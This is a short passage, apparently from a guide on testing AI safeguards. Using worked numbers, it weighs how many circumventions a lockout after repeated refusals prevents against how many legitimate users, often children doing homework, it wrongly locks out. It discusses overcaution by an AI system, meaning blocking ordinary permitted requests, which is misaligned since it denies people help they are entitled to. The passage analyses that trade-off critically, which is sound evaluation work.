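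These side effects are easier to judge when testers compare them with the benefit. Suppose a service has 100,000 users, of whom 5,000 try to get around a safeguard and 18% succeed. A lockout after three refusals lowers that to 10%, which prevents 400 circumventions. It also locks out 2% of the other 95,000 users, or 1,900 people, nearly five for every circumvention prevented. If a quarter of the 400 get the content elsewhere, more than six people are locked out for each person kept from the content. That may be acceptable if the lockout lasts ten minutes and the content could seriously hurt a child, but it would be hard to defend if the lockout were permanent and the children only wanted their homework done.
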